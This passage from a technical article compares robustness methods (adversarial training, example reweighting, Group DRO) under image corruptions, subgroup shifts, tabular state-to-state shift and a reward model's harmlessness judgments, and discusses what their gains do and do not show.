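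This argument doesn't extend to corruptions that change the whole image systematically. Halving the contrast of an image whose values have a standard deviation of 0.2 moves it by about 5.5 in one consistent direction. Adversarial training raised the error by 6.2 percentage points on low-contrast images and by 2.6 points on foggy ones, averaged over the combinations that included it. The uncertainty set provides no guarantee against these corruptions, but that doesn't imply that training will increase the error.

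One possible reason is that adversarial training discourages a network from using features that a tiny, deliberately chosen change can reverse. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that such features aren't necessarily fragile under other shifts. A network that doesn't use them may have fewer useful features left when fog hides the rest of the image.

When the tuning data contained other corruptions, reweighting single examples gave an error of 25.3% on corrupted images, barely different from the 25.1% for ordinary training. Here the uncertainty set did predict the outcome, since reweighting clean photographs can't produce a blurred one.

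Reweighting works better when the shift is a change in proportions. Hanselle and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which most birds appear against their usual background of land or water. The smallest of its four groups has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Accuracy on the worst group was 76.6% with ordinary training, 79.7% with Group DRO, and 82.4% with a milder version that puts less weight on the worst group. The difference between the two robust versions is within the variation between runs, but the milder version's gain over ordinary training is statistically significant. The method helped as predicted, since a change in the size of these groups is inside the set of shifts it defends against.

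The 19 corruptions are a fair test in these experiments because the classifier had seen only clean images. They are less informative for large modern models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C, the standard corruption test for larger images, no longer measures robustness to unfamiliar changes in models trained on web images. Those images already include blur and compression, so a high score may show only that the training data contained the same changes. ImageNet-C scores also no longer distinguish between recent models. The replacement, LAION-C, uses six new distortions designed to be rare even in web data.

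### Natural shifts and ordinary accuracy

Most natural shifts, such as a new hospital or a new camera, have no known radius, so it is hard to say whether they lie inside the set of perturbations a penalty defends against. Some reported results are encouraging. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), for example, reports gains on recordings that nobody altered to cause errors. But a regularizer can produce such gains without protecting against the shift itself, because it also reduces overfitting, and models that do better on ordinary data tend to do better on shifted data.

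*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compared ordinary and distributionally robust methods on many datasets and concluded that improving ordinary accuracy is likely to improve performance under shift. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports results for models trained on data from Arizona, Massachusetts or Michigan and tested in the same state or in another of the three. None of the four models in the table uses a robust method.

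| Model | Same state | Another state |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 77.9% | 77.2% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 78.9% | 78.0% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| TabICL (pretrained model) | 79.6% | 78.3% |

The order is the same in both columns. Replacing the small neural network with XGBoost raises accuracy in another state by about one percentage point, without using an uncertainty set. If a new penalty had produced the same improvement, readers could easily mistake the gain for robustness.

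A fairer test compares models that are equally accurate on clean data, as Roth and colleagues did when they compared penalties under attack. In most tests of adversarial training against attacks, the adversarially trained model is less accurate on clean data than the ordinary one. Hou and Liu's network trained at 8/255 was 11 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network, so better clean accuracy can't explain why it did so much better under attack.

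It doesn't explain Hanselle and colleagues' main results either. On images, reweighting single examples gave the lowest validation loss of any single method, 0.179 compared with 0.201 for ordinary training, but barely changed the error on corrupted images. Adversarial training had a higher validation loss, 0.188, but cut that error by four points. For the reward model, no method lowered the validation loss by more than 0.0001, yet Gaussian noise reduced the error on harmlessness judgments by about ten points.

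That improvement doesn't show that the new judgments lie inside an uncertainty set around the old ones. The adversarial version of the reward model also cut the error by about nine points, even though its radius was at most 3% of the median distance between two training inputs. The shift was milder than it might seem, because the language model that turned each conversation into numbers had already been trained on data from the same collection. The judgments were new only to the small network that scored those numbers.
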